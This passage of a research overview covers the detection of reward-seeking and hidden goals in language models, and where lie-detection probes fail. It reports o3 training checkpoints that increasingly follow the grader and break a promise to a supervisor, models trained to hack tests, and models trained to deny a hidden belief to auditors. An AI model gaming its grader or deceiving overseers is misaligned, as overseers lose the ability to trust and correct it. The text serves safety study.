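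Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against every other party, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

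| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their tests were also more responsive to the grader. On the short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. However, the evidence that responsiveness increases during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes fail to apply what they learned from the documents.

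Researchers could use this experiment to test a probe for reward-seeking. The probe's score should rise between the early and late o3 checkpoints, and it should be higher in the reward hackers than in the original models. Removing the probe's direction should make the model less inclined to follow the grader but still able to describe what the grader rewards. The directions Beigi and colleagues found might well fail this last requirement, because they represent knowledge about the grader. Nobody appears to have run the comparison. It would also have to include the original models, since training on the documents could itself change the activations the probe reads.

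### Why a lie detector can miss a wrong goal

A model can follow its grader without stating anything false. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the late o3 checkpoint wrote working code with single quotes because it predicted that the grader would reward them, although the leadership wanted double quotes. That code contains no false statement for a deception probe to detect. The same limit applies to the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, because it makes no statements.

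Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Under this definition, whether a perfect lie detector responds depends on what the model believes and says about its objective:

| Objective | What the model tells an auditor | Should a lie detector respond? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Admits it | No |
| The grader's approval, but the model is unaware of this | Denies it sincerely | No |
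| The grader's approval, and the model is aware of this | Denies it | Yes |
| What users want | Lies about something else | Yes |

The second row is a realistic possibility. Cooney and colleagues think researchers could probably train a model to have a misaligned goal that it isn't aware of enough to report, even if it were honest. The fourth row is a possible source of false alarms, because a detector can detect a lie without identifying the reason for it.

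Lies about a trained belief or habit have proved difficult to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. An existing linear probe scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie but only 0.52 on the trained models. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

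The first probe's ranking score fell only to 0.75, so part of its collapse came from a badly placed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used larger probes and much more training data on eight models that deny their objective despite having information about it. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of these models. The new probes reached ranking scores of at least 0.90 on five of the eight, a large improvement.

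Cooney and colleagues argue that these may be the most dangerous cases, because a model probably has to be aware of a bad goal to pursue it coherently over many interactions without getting caught. If so, lie detectors could help find the worst goals even though they miss others. The argument doesn't extend to a coding model that has learned to write whatever code its grader scores highly and would say so if asked.
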